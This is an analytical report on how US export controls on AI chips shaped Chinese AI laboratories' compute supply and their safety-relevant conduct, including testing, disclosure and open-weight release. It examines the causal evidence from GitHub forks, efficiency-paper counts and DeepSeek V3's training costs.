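# How US chip denial has affected the safety-relevant conduct of Chinese AI laboratories

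## What chips were withheld, and how much compute Chinese laboratories had

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial-intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes export rules for the US Commerce Department, has revised the restrictions repeatedly, and in November 2026 it extended them to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The US government defends the policy on grounds of national security, but it may also have had unintended effects. Chinese laboratories became known for cheap and efficient models, most of them released those models for anyone to download, and critics call their safety work thin. Whether the shortage of chips caused any of this depends first on how large the shortage was and how much of it resulted from US rules.

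### Terms and laboratories

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through the model and adjusts the weights until the output is good. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users. Both require computing power, or compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models, or it can publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that the training data and training code usually stay private even when the weights are published.

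Five Chinese developers recur in the debate. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded in 2023, belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. It closed its first outside funding round, of $7 billion, only in June 2026, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the Doubao chatbot. The other two are start-ups: Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. Alibaba and ByteDance operate large data centres and can order hundreds of thousands of chips, while Moonshot and Z.ai have no comparable data centres or buying power.

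Chip denial is the US policy of blocking, or requiring a licence for, the supply of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, including remote access to such chips. A laboratory faces compute scarcity when it has less compute than it would buy at the world price if there were no controls. Chip denial does not always cause scarcity, because a company with a good stockpile may hardly notice a new rule. A company can also run short because its own government keeps chips out.

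### The controls on chip sales

The October 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links through which chips exchange data. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, responded with the H800, a version of its leading H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. Link speed matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. A skilled team can hide much of the delay from slower links, as DeepSeek's did. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing in January 2025, judged that the H800 performed much like the H100 for DeepSeek's workloads. They concluded that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023.

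If they are right, the first year of chip denial withheld rather little. DeepSeek used chips available through that gap in the rules to train V3, the December 2024 model that earned the company its reputation for efficiency. Training took almost 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, according to the company's technical report, as summarised in OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*.

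BIS closed the gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test and so brought the H800 under control too. Washington also moved that year to stop Chinese companies from ordering Nvidia chips through overseas affiliates, as The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* recounts. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic but had plenty of fast memory, which made it poor for training and good for inference. Heim and Huang thought this distinction was less reassuring than it seemed, because some of the newer ways of improving a model (generating synthetic training data, reinforcement learning, letting a model reason at length before it answers) depend more on memory than on arithmetic speed. In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory itself but not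 of the H20.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. In July the administration promised to grant licences. Soon afterwards Beijing turned against the chip. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors, state media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the government barred state-funded data centres from using foreign accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

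In December 2025 President Trump cleared a much stronger chip, the H200, for export, with 25% of every sale going to the US Treasury. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, but it now decides case by case for chips below set limits on "total processing performance" and memory bandwidth (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must certify, among other things, that shipments of the product to China and Macau are at most half of its shipments to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also test the chips in the United States. The presumption of refusal stayed in place for Chinese-owned companies that wanted the chips outside China.

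Very little hardware moved at first. Nvidia's finance chief told investors in February that the company had earned nothing from its small H200 licence and did not know whether China would allow imports, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among them, and nobody had received a chip. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Some weeks later ByteDance and Tencent each took delivery of roughly 10,000. Those 20,000 chips are about 5% of the 400,000-odd that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had won approval to buy in January. (Tom's Hardware prints 2.5%, which fits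 only one of the two deliveries.)

### The rule on rented compute

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully avoid many of the export restrictions by using chips in other countries. The rules governed shipments of chips, and those on shipments to China did not apply to a server in Malaysia, even if it did calculations for a Chinese customer. Data centres in South-East Asia built a business on such customers. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

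In mid-November BIS issued an interim final rule restricting remote access to controlled chips, effective 19 November. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the text. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance. According to National Law Review (2026), the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones that share workloads, covers access through middlemen, and includes chips already in place if the operator later takes on such a customer. The rule excludes computing that serves only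 a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks videos or products for users, once the company files for the exclusion.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 990 × 16 comes to roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast and scores the same, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed at lower precision. The H200 does arithmetic at the same rate, which is why it fits under the January ceiling of 21,000. The rental threshold then works out as

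12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760,

or about 750 H100s in round numbers. DeepSeek's V3 cluster, with 2,048 chips of the same arithmetic speed, would score about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. Some further arithmetic shows what remains open. If 750 H100s run for three months at 40% of their peak speed, a common rate for large runs, they perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a ninth of what the largest Chinese training runs have used. Smaller models stay within reach, then, and so does a good deal of inference. A laboratory could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators to serve its users, but a single training run across them would seem to make them "linked".

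The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS regards as likely points of diversion, but exempts buyers headquartered in the United States if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that BIS never enforced.

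Data centres that already served Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Large-scale rental abroad was therefore still lawful for Chinese laboratories up to early December 2026. The rule could have affected what they expected and feared in the last weeks of that period, but not how they trained, tested or released the models of 2023 to 2026.

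### How large the gap is

No Chinese laboratory publishes a full account of its chips, so every measure is indirect. The most direct comparison uses the largest training runs. A ChinaTalk analysis of China's draft controls on the export of AI models cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, that the largest Chinese runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the same estimates, no released Chinese model appeared to have passed 10^26 FLOP as of 20 October 2026. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 25 times as much as the largest Chinese runs.

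At the same 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would finish a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in about two months. A run on the scale of Grok 4, which is 25 times as large, would take 100,000 H100s about five months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. At that rate, a 25-fold increase takes a little over two years.

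The figure of 25 compares Chinese models of 2026 with an American model of 2025. Nobody has published comparable estimates for the closed American models of 2026, so the present gap may well be wider. However, Chinese laboratories that lack compute often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network, and ChinaTalk notes that counting training FLOP makes such models look weaker than they are. The compute used in one training run is also a poor measure of a company's total supply, because a laboratory with plenty of chips may split them among many experiments or use them to serve users.

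The gap is smaller when measured by the performance of the machines each country hosts. Pilz and colleagues assembled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the United States hosted about 75% of their total performance in March 2025 and China about 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and they warn that a machine's location does not determine who uses it. This matters here because a Malaysian data centre full of Chinese customers counts as Malaysian. The difference between 5 to 1 in hosted machines and 25 to 1 in the largest runs could also reflect concentration, since xAI put 200,000 chips into one system while China's stock is divided among many companies. The data are not sufficient to determine how much of the difference is due to concentration.

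### Scarcity that denial did not cause, and denial that did not bite

Several sources of compute softened the effect of the controls, starting with stockpiles. According to Heim and Huang, DeepSeek had run Asia's first cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, and reportedly kept another cluster of 50,000 H800s. They suspect that this early supply made DeepSeek's later efficiency possible, because a team needs many trial runs to learn how to manage with fewer chips. They also stress that the controls would constrain Chinese companies only after a lag, when data centres from before the restrictions needed replacing or enlarging.

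The amount of smuggled compute is harder to estimate. Heim and Huang called the reports of large-scale smuggling credible in January 2025. The largest case since then concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese clients and that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China; the US Justice Department has a criminal investigation under way, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip that the United States has never allowed into China, turned up in a data centre that China Telecom used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed on X in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. He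 presented this as his own research, and no one has confirmed it. If it is true, the laboratories that people cite as proof of how scarcity affects developers had more compute than it seemed.

China's own chips are its fastest-growing source of compute. Tom's Hardware collects the main forecasts. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its earlier output. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic suppliers to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market this year, up from the roughly 50% it forecast last December. The brokerage Bernstein puts Nvidia's share at 66% in 2024, 40% in 2025 and 8% in 2026. These figures are not fully consistent with other estimates, one of which has Nvidia and AMD supplying 2.36 million of some 4 million accelerators in 2025, or 59%, but the forecasts all point to greater reliance on domestic chips.

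A large market share does not guarantee enough compute, especially for training. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, so it went back to Nvidia hardware for training and kept Huawei's for inference. Reliance on Nvidia for training may now be declining. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on in-house chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship models. The DeepSeek report is hard to reconcile with DePue's claim, unless DeepSeek uses both Huawei and Nvidia chips.

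Beijing has made the shortage worse. In the summer of 2026, the United States had licensed up to 100,000 H200 chips per company, but China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, was approving purchases one by one and letting only about 10,000 per buyer onto the mainland. Most of the remaining allowance has to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong, where buyers can presumably still use the chips remotely. Tom's Hardware interprets the 10,000 figure as a deliberate compromise, enough to keep the leading laboratories training but too few to take the inference market away from domestic chipmakers.

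Beijing and Washington both contributed to that part of the shortage. China protects its chip industry partly because Washington showed that it could cut off imported chips. US controls also limited Huawei's output, since the October 2022 package covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips, as BIS notes in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Without any US controls, China would probably have had more Nvidia chips, and Beijing would have had less reason to ration them. It is unclear how much more compute DeepSeek or Moonshot would have bought then, since they would also have needed the money.

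### What the laboratories' leaders say

"Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips," said Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, in a remark that Heim and Huang quote. He also said that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power to match the best foreign results, because weaker methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. That number measures a difference in efficiency, which would exist even if both sides owned the same number of chips, though people often cite it as the size of the chip gap.

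In July 2026, a much more detailed account spread online in the form of a transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors on 20 May. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine, and Bloomberg could not verify it. Fan and Li report, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of what he had told investors. This makes it less likely that the transcript was entirely invented, but it does not confirm any particular figure in it.

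In the transcript, Liang puts DeepSeek's compute at the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. According to *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a digest by the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技), he places the company 12 to 18 months behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute. That is close to the 25-to-1 ratio derived from training runs, but he may have been relying on the same public estimates, so the agreement proves little. If 20,000 is right, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take all of DeepSeek's chips about two years.

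DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng reportedly wanted 200,000 Huawei accelerators to train a frontier model and got 16,000, out of total Huawei capacity of about 750,000 for the year. He expected the shortage to last around three years. OKdiario adds that he equated four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips with one Nvidia chip, and rightly objects that he never said for what task. Chinese media gave figures that imply a ratio of two to one, estimating that a model of 2 trillion parameters would need 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s or around 30,000 Ascend 950s, as The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training* (2026) reports. Liang told investors that the only remaining problem with Huawei's chips was production capacity, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek內部交流會談話曝光 梁文鋒直指輝達「護城河正快速瓦解」*, a Taiwanese report on the same document. By September he was telling investors that he expected Huawei's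 training chips as early as the fourth quarter, as The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported.

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of the Qwen team at Alibaba, a much richer company, also described a shortage. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, he said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while his own team was stretched thin and spent most of its resources on meeting demand. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Heim and Huang observe that AI companies typically spend 60–80% of their compute on serving users. When chips run short, companies still have to serve their customers, so they cut other uses, including experiments, new training runs and any testing that needs many runs of the model.

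Both men had reasons to stress chips. A founder raising money for data centres is likely to say he lacks compute, and a team in second place may find it easier to blame its hardware than its talent or methods. But Liang also cited a shortage of chips when he was not seeking investors, and the estimates of training compute suggest the same.

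## What counts as safety-relevant conduct, and what would show that scarcity changed it

Safety-relevant conduct is anything a developer does that changes the chance of severe harm. It covers testing before release, safeguards, disclosure, how models are released, and which commitments the developer makes and keeps. A laboratory that runs short of chips has to change its plans, but not all of those changes affect safety.

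### The parts of conduct

Testing means checking before release whether a model can do dangerous things. Developers mostly test whether it can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whether it is skilled at cyberattacks and whether it behaves autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. A serious test has to draw out everything the model can do, which may take thousands of attempts with different prompts and tools, so a shortage of chips could directly limit testing.

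Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a filter on its own servers that blocks them. Disclosure is what the developer publishes about its tests, safeguards and accidents. The form of release is whether the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, gives access to a few partners, or publishes the weights for download.

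Commitments are promises specific enough for an outsider to check. The most important are safety frameworks, in which a developer ties a model's dangerous capabilities to required tests, safeguards and limits on release. A framework might state that the company will hold back any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until a filter blocks nearly all such requests. At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Many are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and found that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%. The median score was about 18%, and a company can keep commitments of that quality without doing very much.

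A laboratory's conduct can't be judged only by how dangerous its models are, because a weak model may be harmless even if nobody tested it, and a strong one may be dangerous despite careful work. Chip denial probably reduces capability, which complicates comparisons, because many frameworks require extra protections only once a model reaches a set level of dangerous capability. A laboratory a year behind the leaders may have skipped a protection that its model did not yet need. It is fairer to compare its conduct with what American developers did when their models had similar capabilities than with what they do today.

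Obeying Chinese content rules is also separate from testing for dangerous capabilities. A chatbot could satisfy the regulator on politics and privacy without anyone having checked whether it can help make a nerve agent. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the welfare effects of open-weight release, the rules impose duties on public-facing providers covering content, data, privacy, labelling and incidents. Services that could sway public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. The rules do not cover research or internal use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) proposes extending the existing requirements to make dangerous-capability tests mandatory, which implies that they were not mandatory in 2025.

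A statement about risk by a company's leaders counts as conduct only when it binds them to something. The same paper cites earlier research that found Chinese laboratories acknowledge the practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. Western companies also have a gap between words and practice. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that reviewers of eight leading American and Chinese companies found safety practices well behind the companies' promises.

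### Two hard cases

If a laboratory tests every model for dangerous capabilities but publishes nothing, its testing still counts as safety-relevant conduct as long as a bad result could change what it releases. The laboratory fails on disclosure, however, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that runs no tests. The best-known scorecard has this weakness. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators and gave DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai an F for risk assessment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the reviewers relied largely on public material, supplemented by a survey that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer. An F could therefore mean that a company ran no tests or that it did not publish them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter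 2025* (2025) lists limited disclosure among the causes of the gap between the top three companies and the rest.

Chip denial may make this problem worse by giving laboratories a reason for secrecy. Pilz and colleagues think that China began to publish less about its supercomputers because the US government had often responded to announcements about them. They suggest that the chip controls may have increased this secrecy, particularly among owners of smuggled chips. However, the number of Chinese systems they could add to their dataset rose again in 2024. A laboratory that trained a model on smuggled chips would have a similar reason to disclose little in its technical report. Outsiders might then think the laboratory was testing less when it was only disclosing less.

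Suppose a laboratory publishes a model's weights together with a full safety report. It does well on testing and disclosure, but releasing the weights weakens the model's safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, and a filter on the developer's servers does not cover copies that run elsewhere. The developer cannot withdraw the model if someone later discovers a new danger. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that the Chinese state cannot do so either, because its service rules give it no power to recall copies held abroad.

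Whether such a release was responsible depends on what the tests found. Releasing the model does little harm if they showed convincingly that it adds nothing dangerous to what people can already download. But if they showed that it gives real help with biological weapons, reporting this honestly does not undo the harm of releasing it. An overall safety grade would hide this difference. Scarcity could also lead a laboratory to disclose more and weaken its safeguards at the same time, so each part of its conduct should be assessed separately.

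### The counterfactual and three tests

Testing whether scarcity changed a laboratory's conduct means comparing that conduct with what the same laboratory would have done with unrestricted chips. For DeepSeek in 2024, the comparison is with a company that had the same founder, staff, money, rivals and laws, but could buy as many H100s as it could pay for. If that company would also have published its weights, scarcity did not cause the publication. Chip denial could still have affected conduct without causing scarcity. Even a laboratory with a full stockpile might become more secretive, or lose interest in Western safety norms, because the United States had treated it as an adversary.

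Nobody can observe the imaginary laboratory, but there are three useful tests: timing, dose and comparison.

The timing test is whether conduct changed after the controls tightened. It works badly for the first controls, of October 2022. DeepSeek did not exist before 2023, so it has no earlier record to compare, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the controls came out, which changed the plans of AI companies everywhere. The test works better for later rounds of tightening, but stockpiles delayed the shortage, so a change in conduct within weeks of a new rule is more likely a response to an expected shortage than to an actual one.

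The dose test is whether the most constrained laboratories changed most. If scarcity changed conduct, start-ups such as Z.ai should have changed more than the better-equipped Alibaba. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the safety index, DeepSeek fell from D to F and Z.ai from D to D-, while Alibaba Cloud stayed at D-. These grades support the prediction only weakly, because Z.ai and Alibaba ended with almost the same score, 0.88 and 0.87. Start-ups also have less money and fewer staff, either of which could explain thin safety work.

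The comparison test is whether developers with plenty of chips did the same. Elon Musk's well-supplied xAI also fell from D to F over those months, and the French company Mistral, which the controls on China do not cover, received the lowest score, 0.33. The Future of Life Institute concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem rather than a regional one. A Chinese laboratory's poor grade is therefore not, on its own, evidence that chip denial was responsible. Scarcity may still have affected conduct in China, since different causes can lead to the same conduct.

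### The GitHub study

The main quantitative study, *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026), concerns open models. It combines Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, records from the code-sharing site GitHub, preprints, data on which companies employed the preprints' authors, and US patents.

Their central measure is the fork, a copy of a code repository that a GitHub user makes in his or her own account, usually in order to modify it. They counted forks per repository per week in five-week windows around four US policy events. Three were rounds of export controls, in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The fourth was the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidises chipmaking in the United States. For each group of repositories, they subtracted average forks in the week before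 the event from average forks in every other week. They then compared the changes:

(China, language models − US, language models) − (China, other software − US, other software)

The first bracket removes the effect of anything that raised interest in language models equally in both countries, and the second accounts for a general rise in Chinese coding. If the method works, what remains is a shift toward language models that is specific to China.

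After the events, weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for China-associated language-model repositories and by 0.012 for US-associated ones. The difference, 0.131, is the first bracket of the formula. Jin and colleagues report that the pattern was strongest after the export controls, and they interpret it as a move toward models that Chinese developers could run and modify without foreign permission.

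The weakest part of the method is how it identifies Chinese developers. Jin and colleagues inferred the region from the time of day, counting a fork as Chinese if its recorded hour was 17 or earlier and as American otherwise. The Chinese series therefore covers 18 hours of the day and the American series six. GitHub's public records use Universal Time. If the study does too, the Chinese hours also include the whole working day in Europe and India and the morning in New York. If forks of language-model repositories rose evenly around the clock, with no special Chinese reaction, the 18-hour series would still rise three times as much as the six-hour one. The reported ratio is about twelve, so the longer window explains only part of it, but growing interest in Europe and India could explain much of the rest. Subtracting forks of other software would not remove that growth, because it would be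 specific to language models.

Other news also fell inside the windows. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and the release would have attracted developers even without them. R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous worldwide, followed on 20 January, about two weeks after the window closed. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) suggests that model releases can affect developers' activity. It compares researchers who work on language models with contributors to unrelated software, and reports that the researchers' GitHub activity dipped in the week Meta released LLaMA and then accelerated. The effects of one policy may also fall inside another's window. If the windows extend five weeks on each side, the period after the CHIPS Act overlaps with the period before the October 2022 controls by about 11 days.

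Even a perfect count of Chinese forks would be weak evidence about laboratories, because individual developers make the forks. A student in Chengdu who copies LLaMA adds as much to the Chinese count as one who copies Qwen. Forks measure demand for open models, not laboratories' decisions to supply them. Demand may have encouraged Alibaba to publish Qwen, but the event study does not test that.

### The count of efficiency papers

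Jin and colleagues also examined whether Chinese research shifted toward saving compute. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six topics: compression, efficient fine-tuning, efficient inference, efficient training, memory saving, and edge AI (running models on phones and other small devices). For each topic, they subtracted the US count from the Chinese count in every quarter and measured how much the difference had changed since the third quarter of 2022, just before the first controls. (The figure's caption gives 2020, but the data begin in 2022.) They report that China's emphasis relative to the US rose in several areas, including compression, fine-tuning, inference and edge AI.

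However, the measure uses numbers of papers rather than shares of all papers, so it can rise without any change of emphasis. Suppose efficiency always makes up 10% of AI research in both countries, and each country starts with 1,000 AI papers a quarter. If China grows to 2,000 and the United States to 1,200, China will have 200 efficiency papers and the United States 120. The measure will have risen from 0 to 80, although neither country's priorities have changed. In the study's data, Chinese AI publishing did grow much faster than American publishing between 2015 and 2024. Jin and colleagues also counted each author separately, so a paper by ten people adds ten to the total, and a trend toward larger teams would look like growing interest.

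The search terms include "lightweight network", "embedded device" and "IoT device", and the sample covers computer vision and robotics as well as language models. A paper on object detection for a small drone could therefore count, even though its model was kept small to suit the drone's battery and not because chips were scarce.

The rest of the study covers the use of Chinese models after release. Chinese and American researchers used them at roughly similar rates, and corporate research showed only a slight preference for domestic models. But American patents hardly mention Qwen or DeepSeek, which Jin and colleagues attribute to legal review and political risk. These results describe how Chinese models spread and provide no evidence about why the laboratories released them.

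The title asserts that US policies caused the change, but the abstract says only that the forking is "consistent with a shift toward open infrastructure" and that containment "may" accelerate open innovation. This more cautious claim is about as much as the data can support. The study applies a timing test and a rough comparison between countries, but no dose test, because it does not distinguish developers with many chips from those with few. It bears on only one part of safety-relevant conduct, the form of release, and only indirectly.

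### Other causal studies

A better design would compare companies hit by the controls with companies that narrowly escaped them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for an earlier US rule. In 2006 BIS proposed restricting exports to China of 77 categories of products with military uses, but after public comments it dropped 18 of them from the final 2007 rule. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported restricted products with firms that had imported only products from the 18 dropped categories, and follows both groups until 2013.

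Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell 89.5% from their earlier average. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1% and patent applications by 41.3%, and the increase covered other technologies as well as the restricted ones. Their Chinese suppliers concentrated on replacements, and patent applications for those more than quadrupled. The spared products were not a random sample, since BIS chose them partly for their lower military value and their availability from other countries. Even so, this is much stronger evidence that denial can stimulate innovation than a count of forks is. However, research on the Entity List, a US blacklist of named foreign organisations, has found that listed Chinese firms filed fewer and lower-quality patents afterwards.

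The 2007 case involved makers and buyers of industrial goods, and a rise in research spending does not show whether safety testing rose or fell. There is also no obvious way to repeat the method for AI laboratories, because the October 2022 controls covered every company in China. The roughly ten buyers that Washington cleared for H200 chips in 2026 might one day serve as a comparison group, but a poor one, since they include some of China's richest technology companies.

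Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied how the controls affected supply rather than conduct. Using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024, they estimate that the controls cut US chip exports to China by 21%. That figure covers many kinds of chips, so it does not measure how much AI compute the laboratories lost. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2% as Chinese buyers turned to European and Japanese suppliers, but the rise became visible only after about eight months. If Chinese industry took that long to adjust its purchases, a response on GitHub within five weeks can hardly be a response to scarcity itself.

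The April 2026 conference paper *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition* links successive restrictions on Nvidia chips to later gains on AI benchmarks. But scores rose throughout the industry in those years, including at labs that faced no restrictions, so the sequence alone is weak evidence that the restrictions caused the gains.

Political tension can also change behaviour without any shortage of chips. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) estimates that this tension made ethnically Chinese students 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell 12% to 40%, relative to other fields, in those that US technology restrictions affected. Either result could help explain weaker contact between Chinese laboratories and Western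 safety researchers, even if the laboratories had all the chips they wanted.

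## Whether scarcity caused the turn to efficiency research

If the US controls led Chinese engineers to do more with less compute, the policy was partly self-defeating. The evidence varies by method. DeepSeek designed some of its methods around a defect in the chips that Washington let it buy, but Google was already using others years before the controls.

### The argument from induced innovation

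In 1932 the economist John Hicks proposed that when one input becomes more expensive relative to the others, firms look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. Chip denial makes compute more expensive for a Chinese laboratory, which may have to pay a smuggler's margin, rent abroad or wait. Its engineers cost the same as before, so the laboratory should put more of them to work on saving compute than it would without the controls.

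Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) applied this argument to DeepSeek nine days after R1's release. It argued that American companies can keep adding chips and feel little pressure to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not rely on more computing power and looked for efficient ways to train instead. It concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls may be speeding up China's progress. Its evidence was mostly that the efficient models came after the controls, plus DeepSeek's own cost figures.

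Other industries offer better evidence that scarcity can spur innovation. Liu and colleagues studied the 2007 US export rule and found that the extra innovation grew over time and came mainly from non-state firms, the category to which DeepSeek belongs. But the Chinese suppliers in that study worked on replacements for the restricted goods, which is closer to Huawei's chip programme than to developing a model that needs fewer chips. Rare earths are a closer parallel. After China cut its export quotas in 2010, industries around the world that depended on rare earths innovated more, according to research that Liu and colleagues cite.

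Applied to AI, the theory has a complication. A laboratory's effective compute can be written as

E = e × C,

where C is the compute it has and e is the efficiency with which it uses it. A method that raises e by 20% is worth 400 extra chips to a laboratory with 2,000, and 20,000 extra chips to one with 100,000. The richer laboratory can therefore afford to pay many more engineers to look for it. Scarcity raises the value of each chip saved but lowers the number of chips on which a laboratory can save, and theory alone does not settle which effect is larger.

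RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, responds to the argument that scarcity caused the turn to efficiency research. It points out that American companies also optimise constantly within fixed budgets, and that a laboratory short of compute can run fewer of the experiments it needs to discover better methods. Heim also co-wrote the analysis with Huang, so the two pieces represent one view rather than two independent findings.

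### What V3 cost to train

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives enough detail to check the company's claims. V3 has 37 billion parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six floating-point operations per active parameter per token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, run the token through the model, and the other four work out how each weight should change. The total is

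6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This rule of thumb leaves out the operations needed to compare tokens with one another. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers on the model's hardware, includes them and gives 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion, which would bring the total to 3.7 × 10^24.

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, or about 57 days on its 2,048 chips. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the famous figure of $5.6 million. That figure is a notional rent for one successful run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and trial runs, and Heim and Huang add that it omits the costs of staff, data and building infrastructure. Lin and Heim imply that DeepSeek had invested over $500 million in AI chips, about 90 times the quoted figure.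 V3 also learned some of its reasoning by distillation, which means training on the outputs of another model, in this case one from the R1 series. DeepSeek counts only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, the stage at which this happened, and those can hardly include the chip time used to make the R1-series model.

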